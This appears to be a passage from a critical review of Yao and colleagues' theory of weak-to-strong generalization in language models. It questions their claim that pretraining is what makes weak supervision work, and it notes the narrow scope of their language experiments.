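Yao and colleagues accept that regularization, early stopping or a more capable architecture can be enough to produce a gain under specific assumptions. But they argue that these mechanisms don't explain why weak supervision works reliably in large language models, because training from a random initialization often gets trapped on complex, high-dimensional tasks.

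They also argue that most other accounts implicitly depend on pretraining. In their view, realizability requires good pretrained features, robustness requires a well-trained representation, and a student can hold latent concepts only if it learned them in pretraining. This describes language models reasonably well, but the theorems don't require pretraining. Yao and colleagues list the work of Shin and colleagues both among the accounts that depend on pretraining and among those that show it to be unnecessary.

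The random-feature and convolutional theories choose targets that the student's architecture can learn from a random start, whereas Yao and colleagues choose targets that it cannot learn in the number of steps allowed. Experiments would have to show which choice is closer to a given language task, and Yao and colleagues do not measure how hard any real task is to learn from a random start. Their language experiments cover only helpfulness and harmlessness. They leave mathematical reasoning and coding, the kinds of skill the hard targets are meant to represent, to future work.
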